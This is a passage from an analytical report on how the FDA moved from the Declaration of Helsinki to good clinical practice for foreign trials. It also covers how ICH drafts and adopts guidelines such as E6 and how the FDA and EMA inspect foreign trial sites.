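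### How regulators came to cite different versions

While the WMA revised the Declaration, regulators kept using older versions. The FDA first wrote the Declaration into its rule on foreign drug trials in 1975, using the 1964 version. It moved to the 1975 version in 1981 and to the 1989 version in 1991, according to FDA's *Acceptance of Foreign Clinical Studies* (2001). In 1986 it issued a separate rule for medical devices that cited the 1983 version, and it did not update that rule. The guidance states that the WMA's 2000 revision did not change either regulation.

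The EU's 2001 directive on clinical trials mentions yet another version, the 1996 Declaration, in one of the introductory recitals that explain the law's purpose. So by the end of 2001, a company developing both drugs and devices for the American and European markets could find three versions in the relevant laws, none of which the WMA considered current.

The FDA found only one practical difference between the 1983 and 1989 versions, a statement that the committee reviewing a study should be independent of the investigator and the sponsor. The clause on the best proven method, which Public Citizen had quoted against the HIV trials, was in every version from 1975 to 1996, including both that the FDA cited. The FDA's own rules therefore already contained text very similar to paragraph 29. But FDA staff had been publishing articles on the weaknesses of trials without placebos since 1983, so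 the agency probably did not read the clause as a ban on placebo controls. Paragraph 29 made that reading much harder to defend.

### Why the FDA dropped the Declaration in 2008

The FDA's rule covered foreign trials run without an investigational new drug application, which a sponsor files to get US permission to test a drug. Trials under such an application must follow US rules wherever they take place. The FDA had required trials without one to follow the 1989 Declaration or the host country's law, whichever protected participants more.

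In June 2004 the FDA proposed to require good clinical practice (GCP) instead. The final rule, *Human Subject Protection; Foreign Clinical Studies* (2008), took effect that October. It defines GCP in the FDA's own words instead of citing ICH's guideline, and requires sponsors to submit evidence that they met the standard.

The FDA gave three main reasons in its proposal. First, ICH's guideline on GCP set out each party's duties in more detail than the Declaration did, including monitoring and reporting harm. Second, GCP would do more to improve data quality, since the Declaration condemns badly run trials without explaining how to run them well. Third, the WMA could change the Declaration without the FDA's consent, possibly in ways that conflicted with US law, which might confuse sponsors.

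In the final rule, the FDA said more directly that it could not endorse the 2000 version. US law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA considered paragraph 29 a different standard for designing trials. The scientific concern is that when a new drug does as well as an old one, researchers may not be able to tell whether both worked or neither did without a placebo group. The FDA also thought paragraph 30 raised questions of health care policy outside its job of judging whether products are safe and effective.

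The FDA received 32 comments. Some supported the change, mainly because GCP was already a global standard and would bring foreign trials into line with American ones. Others objected:

| Objection | FDA's reply |
|---|---|
| The Declaration is the international standard for research ethics. | Other texts matter too, including the CIOMS guidelines. |
| Revisions cannot override US law, so they are no reason to delete the reference. | An outdated version confuses sponsors, and updating the rule after each revision would be burdensome, or impossible if the revision conflicted with US law. |
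| Other countries may follow the US example. | The EU did not put the Declaration in the articles of its 2001 directive either. |
| The WMA represents 82 national medical associations, while regulators and industry from the US, the EU and Japan write ICH guidelines. | ICH covers 27 countries, and the public can comment on its drafts. |
| GCP is mostly about procedures and data. | The FDA's definition requires consent, ethics review and protection of participants. |
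| The FDA could require both GCP and the Declaration. | GCP is sufficient, and other US rules deal with conflicts of interest and publication of results. |
| The FDA might accept data from trials that broke the host country's law. | Sponsors must obey local law anyway, and the host country can stop a trial. |

The FDA's reply about the EU omits the 2005 directive, which required trials to follow the 1996 Declaration. The agency made a stronger point when it noted that it had never required trials under its own permits to follow the Declaration, so the old rule had held some foreign trials to a text that did not apply to American ones.

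The strongest challenge to the FDA was the suggestion that it require both texts. Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki* called them complementary, and the FDA could have kept the 1989 version alongside GCP without accepting paragraphs 29 or 30. The FDA's best answer was that citing an obsolete text causes confusion, but it evidently tolerated this for devices, because it kept the 1983 version in its device rule for another decade. FDA's *Human Subject Protection; Acceptance of Data From Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2018) replaced that version with GCP for trials that enrolled their first participant on or after 21 February 2019.

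Public Citizen's point about local law matters most for forum shopping. The group feared that companies might break the law in less important markets to win approval in their main market, the United States. Under the old rule, compliance with a host country's stricter law was one of the FDA's own conditions for acceptance. Since 2008 the host country has had to enforce such a law itself, and some countries have little capacity to do so.

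Critics reacted angrily. Goodyear, Lemmens and colleagues (2009), in *Does the FDA have the authority to trump the Declaration of Helsinki?*, thought the rule had more to do with imperialism than harmonization. McGill University's *Change in FDA's ethical guidelines for clinical trials troubling* reports that the research ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues made similar criticisms in The Lancet. These critics were writing within months of the change, too early to know whether participants would be worse off.

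### The placebo rule in 2013 and 2024

The WMA later withdrew much of what it had conceded in 2001. Under the 2013 version, a methodological need was no longer enough by itself. Where a proven treatment exists, researchers may use a placebo only if they have compelling methodological reasons and participants will not face additional risks of serious or irreversible harm from missing the best proven treatment. The HIV trials would fail this test unless "proven" means proven and locally available, and the WMA has still not explicitly said whether it does.

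The 2024 revision kept both conditions and made smaller changes. According to its notes, the WMA workgroup first proposed allowing placebos whenever no "safe and effective" treatment existed, so that researchers would not have to give a control group a proven but highly toxic treatment. Members of a confederation of Latin American and Caribbean medical associations feared that sponsors would abuse this wording, and the workgroup dropped it. The final text also allows for more than one best proven treatment.

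The FDA's Marston and Meeker-O'Connell described the placebo meeting in Brazil as one of the "spicier" ones. Participants from poorer countries worried that people in trials would not get standard care, while others questioned whether standard care was the same everywhere or even knowable. Marston said the FDA had corrected a false impression that it was hostile to the Declaration. She said the agency supports the Declaration's general principles, but that it and the World Medical Association address different audiences. That may well be true of the FDA in 2024, but in 2008 the agency rejected two specific paragraphs of the Declaration.

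### Fixed and changing references

A regulator that gives an outside text legal force by citing a particular version keeps control of the law, but the law falls behind whenever the outside body revises the text. Citing whichever version is current avoids this problem but lets the outside body change the law. If the FDA had cited the current version in 2000, four clinicians and a vote of the WMA's assembly would have changed the conditions for selling drugs in the United States. Few governments would give an outside body that power, even if its revision process were better than the WMA's.

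The FDA avoided the problem by writing its own definition of GCP. If many regulators did the same, they would no longer share a text, and their rules would stay similar only as long as their definitions did. ICH's guideline refers to the Declaration's principles without naming a version, so the reference never goes out of date, but it is too vague for a sponsor to know whether a placebo is allowed. Ramin Parsa-Parsi, who led the WMA's work on the 2013 revision, described the Declaration to CMAJ as an umbrella for other guidelines, and ICH's general reference fits that role.

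The WMA created the same problem for itself in 2024, when it required some research databases to be consistent with its Declaration of Taipei. Any update to the Declaration of Taipei will now change what the Declaration of Helsinki requires. The FDA objected to that reference on grounds much like those it gave in 2008.

The WMA's stricter text was only part of the reason the FDA broke with the Declaration. The agency was already behind when the dispute over paragraph 29 peaked in 2000. It had not adopted the 1996 version, and its device rule was older still. Slow rulemaking explains this lag, but the 2000 revision better explains why the FDA stopped trying to catch up, since it had updated its drug rule twice before and now said that it could not endorse the new text. Softening paragraph 29 in 2001 did not reverse the FDA's position, and the WMA lost some goodwill among the critics who had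 wanted the stricter rule.

According to figures that Public Citizen cited, the number of new foreign investigators in the FDA's database had grown from 988 in 1990–1992 to 5,380 in 1996–1998. The FDA's condition for accepting foreign trials was therefore becoming more important just as the FDA was removing the Declaration from it. A sponsor can now run a placebo trial abroad that breaches the Declaration and still use the results to seek US approval, as long as an ethics committee approved the trial and it met the FDA's definition of GCP.

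## How the International Council for Harmonisation writes and adopts technical rules

When the FDA replaced the Declaration of Helsinki with good clinical practice (GCP), it adopted a standard it had helped write through ICH. A regulator that helps draft a text is unlikely to end up with one it cannot accept, which was the FDA's problem with the Declaration in 2000. But drug companies also take part, so they can influence the rules that bind them, and critics have argued that this weakened safety testing.

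### Why regulators and companies founded ICH

Before 1990, a company that wanted to sell one medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States had to meet three sets of requirements. The most urgent problem, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), was stability testing, which shows how long a medicine keeps in storage. Each market had its own expectations, so companies ran several studies to answer much the same question. Regulators also had different rules for testing whether a drug harms reproduction, and repeating those tests cost money and used more animals.

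The European Commission, the FDA and Japan's health ministry saw these differences as an economic burden. According to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, the Commission took the initiative to reduce duplicate trials and simplify the assessment of new medicines. ICH began in April 1990 as the International Conference on Harmonisation. Its six founding parties were a regulator and an association of research-based drug companies from each of the three regions.

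The founders of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) wanted companies to test a medicine once and use the results everywhere. They were not trying to stop forum shopping. A shared technical standard saved companies money, which gave them a reason to support ICH's rules that they never had for the Declaration of Helsinki.

Patients had no seat at ICH when it was founded. Fernand Sauer, a former representative of the European Commission, recalls in ICH's history that only a few patient organizations had a voice even at the national level in the late 1980s. The founding regulators thought WHO could best represent patients' interests, so Sauer invited it to become a permanent observer.

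### What the reforms of 2012 and 2015 changed

A steering committee ran ICH for its first two decades. According to VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH Website* (2017), the committee decided whether to adopt each project, including new topics and the maintenance of existing guidelines. Because half of the founding parties were trade associations, companies shared in decisions that governments normally make alone.

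In 2012 the committee gave regulators the final say over guidelines. RAPS's *ICH to minimize role of industry in harmonization* reports that the American, European and Japanese regulators could also start work on a topic without industry's support if all three agreed.

On 23 October 2015, ICH became a nonprofit association under Swiss law and replaced "Conference" in its name with "Council". An assembly of all members now makes the main decisions, and regulators from any country and global industry associations can apply to join. Before then, only the regulators of the EU, Japan, the United States, Canada and Switzerland had full status, according to the announcement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *ICH announces organisational changes as it marks 25 years of successful harmonisation* (2015).

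As chair of the assembly, Lindström-Gommers (2016) set out the aims of the 2015 reform in *ICH Reform*. They included separating the regulators' role in decisions more clearly from that of the companies they regulate, and relying less on industry money by charging every member a fee.

Industry still kept a good deal of influence. The three founding trade associations have permanent places on the management committee, which recommends topics to the assembly. EFPIA, the European association, appoints experts to all of ICH's working groups. Industry members can also vote in the assembly on some matters, though not on adopting guidelines.

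### How a guideline passes through the five steps

ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6, shows how the procedure works. Any member or observer can propose a new guideline or a revision. The management committee screens the proposals, and the assembly chooses among them once a year. If members cannot agree, only the regulators vote. By 2021 no vote had been needed, because the assembly had approved every topic by consensus.

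The assembly chose the third revision of E6, called E6(R3), as a topic in June 2019, according to *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process* (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, 2020). After the assembly chooses a topic, a small informal group writes a concept paper describing the problem and the questions to settle, and a business plan covering the costs and benefits of a common rule. In November 2019 the European Commission showed the E6(R3) concept paper to an expert group with members from each EU country's regulator and ethics committees, but only five countries responded.

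After this preparation, the guideline goes through five formal steps:

1. An expert working group of up to 25 people drafts a technical document. Regulators and industry associations both appoint experts, who have to reach a consensus. The step ends when the members' lead experts sign the document.
2. The assembly decides in two stages. All members, including industry, first seek consensus on the technical document. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline for public comment. E6(R3) reached this point in May 2023.
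3. Regulators publish the draft in their own regions and collect comments. The working group revises the text, again by consensus, and the regulators' experts alone sign the result.
4. The regulators in the assembly adopt the final guideline, as they did with E6(R3) in January 2025.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own procedures. In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency endorses the text, and the agency usually publishes it six months before it applies.

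Industry's formal say ends halfway through the second step, but its influence lasts longer because its experts stay in the working group while the group deals with public comments. Trade associations cannot veto the final text, but they have helped draft the guideline, approved it once and helped revise it before regulators vote.

A working group's leader, called the rapporteur, can also come from industry. Since the 2015 reform, a separate regulatory chair, drawn from the regulators, has kept the group to its procedures, timetable and objectives. This is a sensible check on the process, though the rapporteur still guides the scientific discussion.

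Much of the bargaining takes place out of public view. In its own account of its success, ICH praises after-hours conversations, well-timed coffee breaks and evening meetings in which members compare notes on each working group. This informality helps experts compromise, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether members dropped a requirement because the science was weak or because a company found it expensive.

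### The versions of E6

ICH has published four main texts on GCP:

| Text | Date adopted | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| E6 | 1996 | Duties of investigators, sponsors, monitors and ethics committees |
| E6(R2) | November 2016 | Additions on electronic records and on focusing checks where the risks are greatest |
| E6(R3), principles and Annex 1 | January 2025 | A complete rewrite that asks for effort in proportion to a trial's risks |
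| E6(R3), Annex 2 | June 2026 | Newer trial designs and sources of data |

ICH started planning to replace the 2016 version almost as soon as it was finished. By mid-2017 the assembly had backed a plan called "GCP Renovation", as RAPS's *ICH offers updates on new members* reports. The FDA and the Japanese industry association had proposed this plan and another on electronic records.

Annex 2 covers trials with some activities away from the clinic, trials built into ordinary medical care, and the use of data from sources such as patients' health records. Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, found no major changes from the November 2024 draft. But the final text does specify that participants can give informed consent over a video call, and that sponsors must make sure data from ordinary care are fit for their purpose.

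Regulators brought the 2025 text into effect at different times. It has applied in the EU since 23 July 2025. The FDA published it as nonbinding guidance in September 2025. In China it applies to trials that start on or after 31 March 2026. A company that began a trial in both the EU and China in late 2025 therefore had to work with two editions of GCP.

That gap lasted about eight months. The FDA's rule on medical devices, by contrast, cited the 1983 Declaration of Helsinki until 2019. ICH's members keep up with revisions better partly because they agree to each one before it takes effect and ICH expects them to implement what they adopt. The FDA had not agreed to the Declaration's revisions beforehand and was not expected to implement them.

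### What a regulator must do to join

To join ICH, a regulator must already have implemented three of its guidelines: Q1 on stability testing, Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients (the substances in a medicine that produce its effect) and E6 on GCP. Lindström-Gommers adds that it must have attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years and appointed experts to working groups.

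New members must then submit a plan for implementing five more guidelines within five years. These cover safety reports, the standard medical vocabulary used in them, and the common format for marketing applications. ICH expects members to implement all its other guidelines as soon as possible. South Africa's regulator had to give a formal presentation on its progress before ICH admitted it in November 2025, according to SAHPRA (2025).

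The condition is clever because a regulator has to change its own rules before it can vote on future ones. But of the three entry guidelines, only E6 matters much for forum shopping, because it protects the people in trials. Q1 and Q7 deal with the quality of medicines.

The entry guidelines also change. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that ICH published a new version of Q1 in November 2026, and E6 has changed since many current members qualified. Nigeria and South Africa, for example, had implemented the 2016 version of E6 when ICH surveyed them in 2024. Members therefore have to keep updating their rules, and ICH needs a way to check whether they do.

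Regulators have had good reasons to accept these demands. Members can vote and appoint experts to working groups, whereas most observers can only attend meetings. Membership also used to bring a reputation for strictness, because WHO's definition of a "stringent regulatory authority" depended on it. Opening ICH to more countries spread its rules further but made membership a weaker sign that a regulator was strict. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that ICH's changes led WHO to propose a new definition.

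ICH had eight members and two observers when it completed its reform in 2015, and 18 members and 33 observers by June 2021. Swissmedic reported that ICH had 25 members and 41 observers in November 2025, after Nigeria and South Africa joined as members. In June 2026, the assembly added Pakistan and New Zealand as observers, which raised the number of observers to 43, and the number of members stayed the same.

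### Do members follow the guidelines?

In 2024, ICH commissioned the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a British subsidiary of the information company Clarivate, to carry out its latest study of implementation. The study covered 64 guidelines, 19 regulatory authorities and 26 international drug companies, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. Regulators declared which guidelines they had implemented, companies gave their view of the same regulators' implementation, and CIRS compared the answers.

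The regulators and companies largely agreed. All the regulators and 70% of the companies responded, according to GMP Publishing's *ICH*, so about 11 of the companies that CIRS approached did not take part. Eglovitch (2024) reports in *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* that implementation rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024 for the five guidelines that new members must implement first. For the remaining guidelines, which have the lowest priority, it rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024.

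The lower figure for the priority guidelines is odd. One likely reason is that several of them require a regulator to build electronic systems for receiving safety reports and applications, which costs more than publishing a translated text. The figures also come from a changing group of regulators, which could explain part of the rise.

ICH distinguishes three levels of compliance. A regulator has implemented a guideline when it declares that it has done so, usually by publishing the text. Implementation is adequate if the regulator made no changes, or only justified ones that do not increase the regulatory burden. Adherence means the regulator consistently applies the guideline in practice.

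The study's evidence is weakest on adherence, the measure that matters most for forum shopping. Regulators had a reason to describe themselves favorably, because ICH used the results to decide who could stand for election to its management committee. Companies' answers are a useful check on regulators that demand too much, since companies pay for the extra work. But they are a poor way to detect lax regulators, because a company that benefits from quick, superficial reviews of its trials has no reason to complain about them in a survey.

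An earlier round of the survey also suggests some caution about the entry condition. RAPS's *ICH survey shows wide adoption of guidelines* reports that observers changed the guidelines most often and founding members least often. Q1 and Q7, two of the three guidelines required for entry, were among those regulators changed the most. The regulators considered all their changes justified, and some may well have been, but a guideline counted as "implemented" can evidently still differ from the ICH text.

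The study therefore gives good evidence that ICH's texts have spread, including to large newer members such as Brazil and China, but little evidence about how strictly anyone reviews a trial. A better test of strictness would be to send the same flawed protocol to several regulators that had all implemented E6 and compare their decisions.

### Did harmonization lower standards?

When regulators agree on a common rule, some may have to give up a stricter one. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued that this happened with safety testing. In *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), they examined how ICH set toxicology standards during the 1990s and concluded that regulators and large companies had used the language of innovation and scientific progress to justify looser tests. In a 2003 article, they made a similar argument about tests for whether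 medicines cause cancer.

Since the 1970s, regulators had generally wanted two studies of whether a drug could cause cancer, one in rats and one in mice. Researchers gave the animals the drug for two years, most of a rodent's life, and then looked for tumors. ICH changed these requirements in two main ways.

The first change reduced the number of long studies required. Under guideline S1B, adopted in 1997, companies still had to do one, usually in rats, but they could replace the two-year mouse study with a shorter test, such as six months of treatment in mice genetically altered to develop tumors quickly. The two-year mouse study used at least 500 animals, and the shorter test cut that number by more than half. Companies could still choose the two-year study.

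The second change, in guideline S1C, allowed companies to stop at a dose that gives the animals 25 times a patient's exposure to the drug. Regulators had previously wanted animals to receive the highest dose they could tolerate. Exposure here is the area under the curve of the drug's concentration in the blood over time, so it reflects both how much of the drug the body absorbs and how long the drug stays there.

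Suppose a patient's exposure is 4 units, and rats can tolerate a dose that gives them 160. Under the older approach a company would test up to 160 units, but under S1C it can stop at 100. If the drug causes tumors in rats only above 120 units, the S1C study will miss them. This matters if a tumor at 30 times a patient's exposure indicates a risk to people rather than an effect of overloading the rat.

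ICH justified dropping the requirement for a second long study on the grounds that the study was expensive, that it used many animals, and that mouse tumors had very rarely been the sole reason for a regulator's decision. Abraham and Reed thought these reasons did not show that safety would be preserved. They objected that ICH accepted the new tests before anyone had properly established how well they worked. They also noted that companies saved time and money, while patients would bear the risk of a missed carcinogen.

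They were right about the timing. ICH accepted tests in genetically altered mice in 1997, but the main international project to evaluate such tests, run by the International Life Sciences Institute, did not publish its results until 2001. The argument from past decisions was also weaker than it looked, because a study that seldom changes a decision can still be worth doing if it occasionally keeps a dangerous drug off the market.

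The scientific reply is that the old tests were a poor standard. Rodents given very large doses for most of their lives often develop tumors through mechanisms that do not operate in people, so long studies produce many false alarms. Jan Willem van der Laan, Frank Sistare and Kumiko Ogawa, three experts who worked on the later revision of S1B, defend the changes, writing in ICH's history. They call the exposures needed to reach the highest tolerable dose "exorbitant" and say the new limit spares animals distress. On this view, ICH removed tests that gave regulators little information, without reducing protection for patients.

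ICH revised S1B more carefully. In 2012 it began evaluating whether regulators could predict the result of the two-year rat study from what they already knew about a drug. Over eight to nine years, companies submitted their predictions before they had the results, and regulators made their own. A drug's pharmacology, meaning how it acts on the body, helped predict both positive and negative results.

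ICH adopted the revised guideline in August 2022. For some small-molecule drugs (conventional chemical medicines rather than biological products such as proteins), a company can now argue from existing evidence that a two-year rat study would add nothing useful. If the company also uses the short mouse test, the drug can reach patients without a two-year study in either species.

The evaluation measured how well experts could predict tumors in rats, not cancer in people, but it is still a reasonable basis for the change. Regulators lose little by giving up rat studies if those studies are bad at predicting human cancer. If the studies are good at it, regulators need an accurate forecast of their results, and the evaluation tested whether experts could provide one. ICH had no comparable test of the short mouse studies when it accepted them in 1997.

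Abraham and Reed established that ICH reduced the testing it required and that it did so in 1997 on incomplete evidence, but nobody has shown that the changes led to more cancer among patients. That would be difficult to find out because cancers can take decades to appear and many people develop them without taking the drug in question.

Other changes were compromises. ICH's experts report that it shortened long-term toxicity studies in non-rodents from 12 months to nine. That was still longer than the six months EU law had accepted. E6 raised requirements in many places by introducing detailed duties on consent, ethics review and monitoring where national rules had been vague or missing. Toshiyoshi Tominaga, a Japanese regulator and former vice-chair of ICH's assembly, credits E6 with making doctors less paternalistic about consent.

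A stronger reason to worry is that ICH considers a guideline inadequately implemented if a regulator adds a burdensome safety requirement to it. Hironobu Hiyoshi, who represents Japanese drug companies, writes in ICH's history that regulators should avoid both adding and omitting requirements. Unlike the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets a minimum that any country can exceed, ICH's guidelines set a minimum and also discourage countries from exceeding it.

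Harmonization can therefore discourage forum shopping either by tightening the lenient country's rules or by loosening the strict country's, but only tightening gives participants or patients more protection. Counting the countries that share a rule does not show whether protections were tightened or loosened.

### Rules that newer members did not write

Objectors to the FDA's 2008 rule had complained that regulators and companies from three rich regions wrote ICH's guidelines. ICH's history supports their complaint. ICH produced nearly 30 guidelines in its first decade. It set up a group to work with other regions in 1999 and let that group's regional bodies observe its working groups from 2004. But regulators from outside the founding regions could not serve as experts in the working groups until 2011, 15 years after ICH adopted the first version of E6.

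By 2016 ICH had more than 60 guidelines, and most of today's members have joined since then. These newer members had to implement three of the guidelines to join and are now working through the rest. For example, *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026), a notice from the Egyptian Drug Authority, sets out the regulator's position on adopting ICH's guidelines on the quality of medicines. ICH wrote most of these guidelines before Egypt had a vote.

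Newer members can influence guidelines adopted after they join. The regulators of Brazil, China, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey were all members by June 2020, while the working group was still drafting E6(R3), so they could vote on it. The assembly also elects some members of the management committee. China, Singapore and South Korea had seats by 2018, and Citeline's *Brazilian Regulator Wins Place On ICH Management Committee* reports that Brazil later won one too.

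African regulators joined ICH later. Egypt was the first to become a member, according to Citeline's *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP*. Nigeria and South Africa joined ten months after ICH adopted the main text of E6(R3), but in time to vote on Annex 2.

ICH decides almost everything by consensus among experts, so a vote gives a member less influence than it seems to. In May 2021, 441 of the 759 experts in ICH's working groups (58%) came from the founding members and the long-standing regulators of Canada and Switzerland, while 29% came from all other members. Attendance is also expensive, because members and observers pay their own way to meetings and a regulator has to attend several before it can apply for membership. A small agency may also have nobody to spare for a working group that meets for years.

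Experts also disagree about whether poorer countries should aim for the full standard. Cathy Parker, a former Canadian regulator, argues in ICH's history that regulators and manufacturers in these countries should plan to implement the key guidelines fully, because even those that fall short will improve by trying. Mike Ward, who has worked for Health Canada and WHO, agrees that relevant ICH guidelines should define requirements there, but says this will take continued help to strengthen the countries' regulators. Ward's position is more realistic, because a regulator with few inspectors can publish E6 in a few months but may need many years to check that researchers follow it.

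Little research exists to settle the question. Lembit Rägo, the secretary-general of CIOMS, used ICH's anniversary to call for a fund to support independent studies of how ICH guidelines affect drug development and what makes the guidelines hard to implement. He wanted ICH to rely more on evidence and less on expert opinion.

Countries that find the full standard too demanding can remain observers, with no duties under ICH's rules. A sponsor looking for lenient review may therefore find it even in a country whose regulator regularly attends ICH meetings.

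## How regulators enforce common rules on foreign trials, and what the record shows

A drug regulator usually cannot stop a trial in another country, but it can refuse to accept the results. In 2008, the FDA replaced the Declaration of Helsinki with good clinical practice (GCP) as its condition for accepting drug trials conducted abroad, which is set out in 21 CFR 312.120. The regulation is legally binding, but its effect on sponsors depends on how often the FDA checks beyond the documents they submit and what they lose if it finds a problem.

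### A trial in Peru under the FDA's rule

An American company that tests a new blood pressure drug only in Peru does not have to file an investigational new drug application, because the US law behind that requirement covers interstate commerce and does not apply to trials held entirely abroad. If the company files one anyway, the FDA has 30 days to review the protocol and can block the trial before anyone enrols. Otherwise, the FDA may not learn of the trial until it receives the results.

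The company must then show that the trial followed GCP. Guidance from the FDA (2012) explains what it has to provide:

- **Ethics committee.** The company gives the committee's name and address, states that it was properly constituted and summarizes its decision. A list of approval dates may be enough. The members' names and qualifications stay in the company's files unless the FDA asks for them.
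- **Consent.** The company describes how investigators obtained it.
- **Incentives.** A model consent form or a short description of any payments will do.
- **Monitoring.** The company explains how it checked that hospitals followed the protocol and how it trained the investigators. It also says whether they promised in writing to follow GCP.

The company must also describe the investigators' qualifications, the hospitals, the drug and the results, and show that the study was well controlled.

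The Peruvian committee does not have to follow American rules, or even ICH's. The FDA wants a reasonable number of members who can judge the science, the medicine and the ethics. This flexibility is sensible, since committees differ between countries for good reasons, but it limits how well the rule can prevent forum shopping. The FDA learns that a committee approved the trial, but very little about how carefully the committee reviewed it. The rule also does not require the company to disclose that another committee rejected the trial. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell ethics committees about earlier reviews of the same study. It dropped the idea in 2006 because it saw too little evidence of a problem.

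The FDA must also be able to check the data on site if it considers this necessary, so hospitals may have to open patients' records to its inspectors. The company must keep its own records for two years after the FDA decides on the application.

A company can ask the FDA to waive any of these requirements, but it must explain why it cannot or need not comply, propose another way to achieve the same purpose, or give another justification. For example, a country's privacy law might forbid a hospital from disclosing its records. The FDA would then rely on the data only if it and the company agreed on another way to validate them. By 2012 the agency had received few such requests.

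If the Peruvian trial breaches GCP, the FDA will not accept it as support for the application. The company must still submit the data, and the FDA will examine them for signs that the drug is unsafe, which can count against the application. This is a good rule, because without it a company could withhold evidence of a dangerous side effect by admitting that the trial was unethical.

An application to the FDA that rests only on foreign data must meet GCP and also show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent had tested in a trial held only in China. Its advisers had voted 14 to 1 to require further evidence relevant to the United States. This requirement makes it riskier to move a whole trial to one country, but it affects companies seeking patients as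 much as those seeking lenient reviewers.

The EU also accepts foreign data only from trials that met the ethical requirements of GCP. When a company seeks EU-wide approval for a medicine, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) can request an inspection, which inspectors from the member states carry out, as Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings*. These inspectors base most of their findings on ICH's E6 guideline, whereas FDA inspectors cite American regulations and treat E6 as guidance.

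### How far the FDA and EMA rely on each other

No regulator can visit every hospital, so an obvious remedy seems to be reliance, in which one regulator uses another's inspection in place of its own. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began working together on good clinical practice (GCP) inspections in 2009. The EMA reports that during the pilot they exchanged more than 250 documents on 54 medicines and organized 13 collaborative inspections. A later pilot included Japan's regulator, the PMDA. The three agencies discussed 59 marketing applications and analyzed 20 that all three had received at about the same time, covering 209 inspections. The FDA now also works with the British and Canadian regulators, according to its *Good Clinical Practice (GCP) Inspection Collaboration with International Regulators for Drug Development*.

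Regulators mostly share information about foreign trials and do not fully rely on each other's inspections. GAO's *Clinical Research* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that the FDA recognizes some foreign inspections of drug factories but cannot do the same for clinical research. FDA officials explained that each country inspects research against different legal requirements, so the FDA only takes other regulators' reports into account. In 2022 it received 20 documents relating to 11 marketing applications and sent 76 relating to 52. Common rules evidently do not make inspections interchangeable if each regulator still enforces its own law.

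Sellers and colleagues, who worked at the two agencies, tested how closely the agencies' inspections agreed. They found 49 cases between 2009 and 2015 in which both agencies had inspected the same place for the same trial. Twenty-six cases involved clinical investigators (the doctors who run a trial at each site), and 23 involved sponsors or contract research organizations (companies that run trials for sponsors). The researchers excluded findings that only one agency would normally look for. Then, among the cases where at least one agency found a problem in a given area, they calculated the share where both did.

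| Area, at clinical investigators' sites | Sites with a finding by either agency | Sites with findings by both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the protocol | 25 | 22 | 88% |
| Documentation | 25 | 17 | 68% |
| Protection of participants | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| Handling of the study drug | 23 | 10 | 43% |

Sellers and colleagues call the findings comparable and take them as support for continued collaboration. That is fair for protocol compliance, but the results for participant protection are much less reassuring. Of the 19 sites with a participant protection problem, five had one reported only by the FDA and three had one reported only by the European inspectors. Either agency would have missed problems by relying entirely on the other. The measure of agreement is also generous, because it counts a match whenever both agencies found a problem in the same area, even if they found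 different ones. Some of the missed problems were minor, however, such as sending a protocol amendment to an ethics committee late.

Collaboration is still worthwhile, because a regulator that would otherwise have no information about a site gains a lot from another regulator's report, even an incomplete one. But the evidence supports using foreign inspections to cover more sites more strongly than it supports using them to replace a regulator's own inspections.

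### How few sites inspectors reach

The best figures on inspection coverage are old and come from *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog. It examined marketing applications that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. The FDA had inspected 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of 5,459 American sites (1.9%). It inspected sites in only 20 of the 72 countries where the trials took place. Peru had 13,628 participants, the fourth-largest number, but no inspections.

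For the rest, FDA reviewers relied mainly on sponsors' own statements that they had followed GCP and descriptions of how they had done so. The FDA would probably have accepted paperwork from the hypothetical company in Peru without an inspection.

The more foreign sites at which a sponsor breaks the rules, the more likely the FDA is to inspect one of them. If the FDA picked 0.7% of sites at random, a company that broke the rules at one site would have a 0.7% chance of a visit there, while a company that broke them at 50 would have about a 30% chance that inspectors visited at least one (1 − 0.993⁵⁰). The FDA also tends to choose sites with many participants, which should improve its chances of finding problems that matter to the result. Inspection at this rate could deter a company from breaking the rules everywhere, but it does little about a single careless hospital, and inspectors still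 have to notice the problem.

More recent sources give the number of inspections but not the share of sites inspected. According to GAO, the FDA's inspections of clinical research for drugs peaked in fiscal year 2017 and then fell by nearly half, largely because of the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. They have since partly recovered. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 1,076 inspections that the agency finished classifying that year, including 609 of clinical investigators. The total also covers animal laboratories and safety monitoring of drugs already on sale. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* reports over 1,000 inspections for 2025 before the year had ended. In Europe, EMA's committee requested 67 of the GCP inspections that took place in 2023, nine of them in response to a specific concern, according to the *Annual Report of the GCP Inspectors'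 Working Group*.

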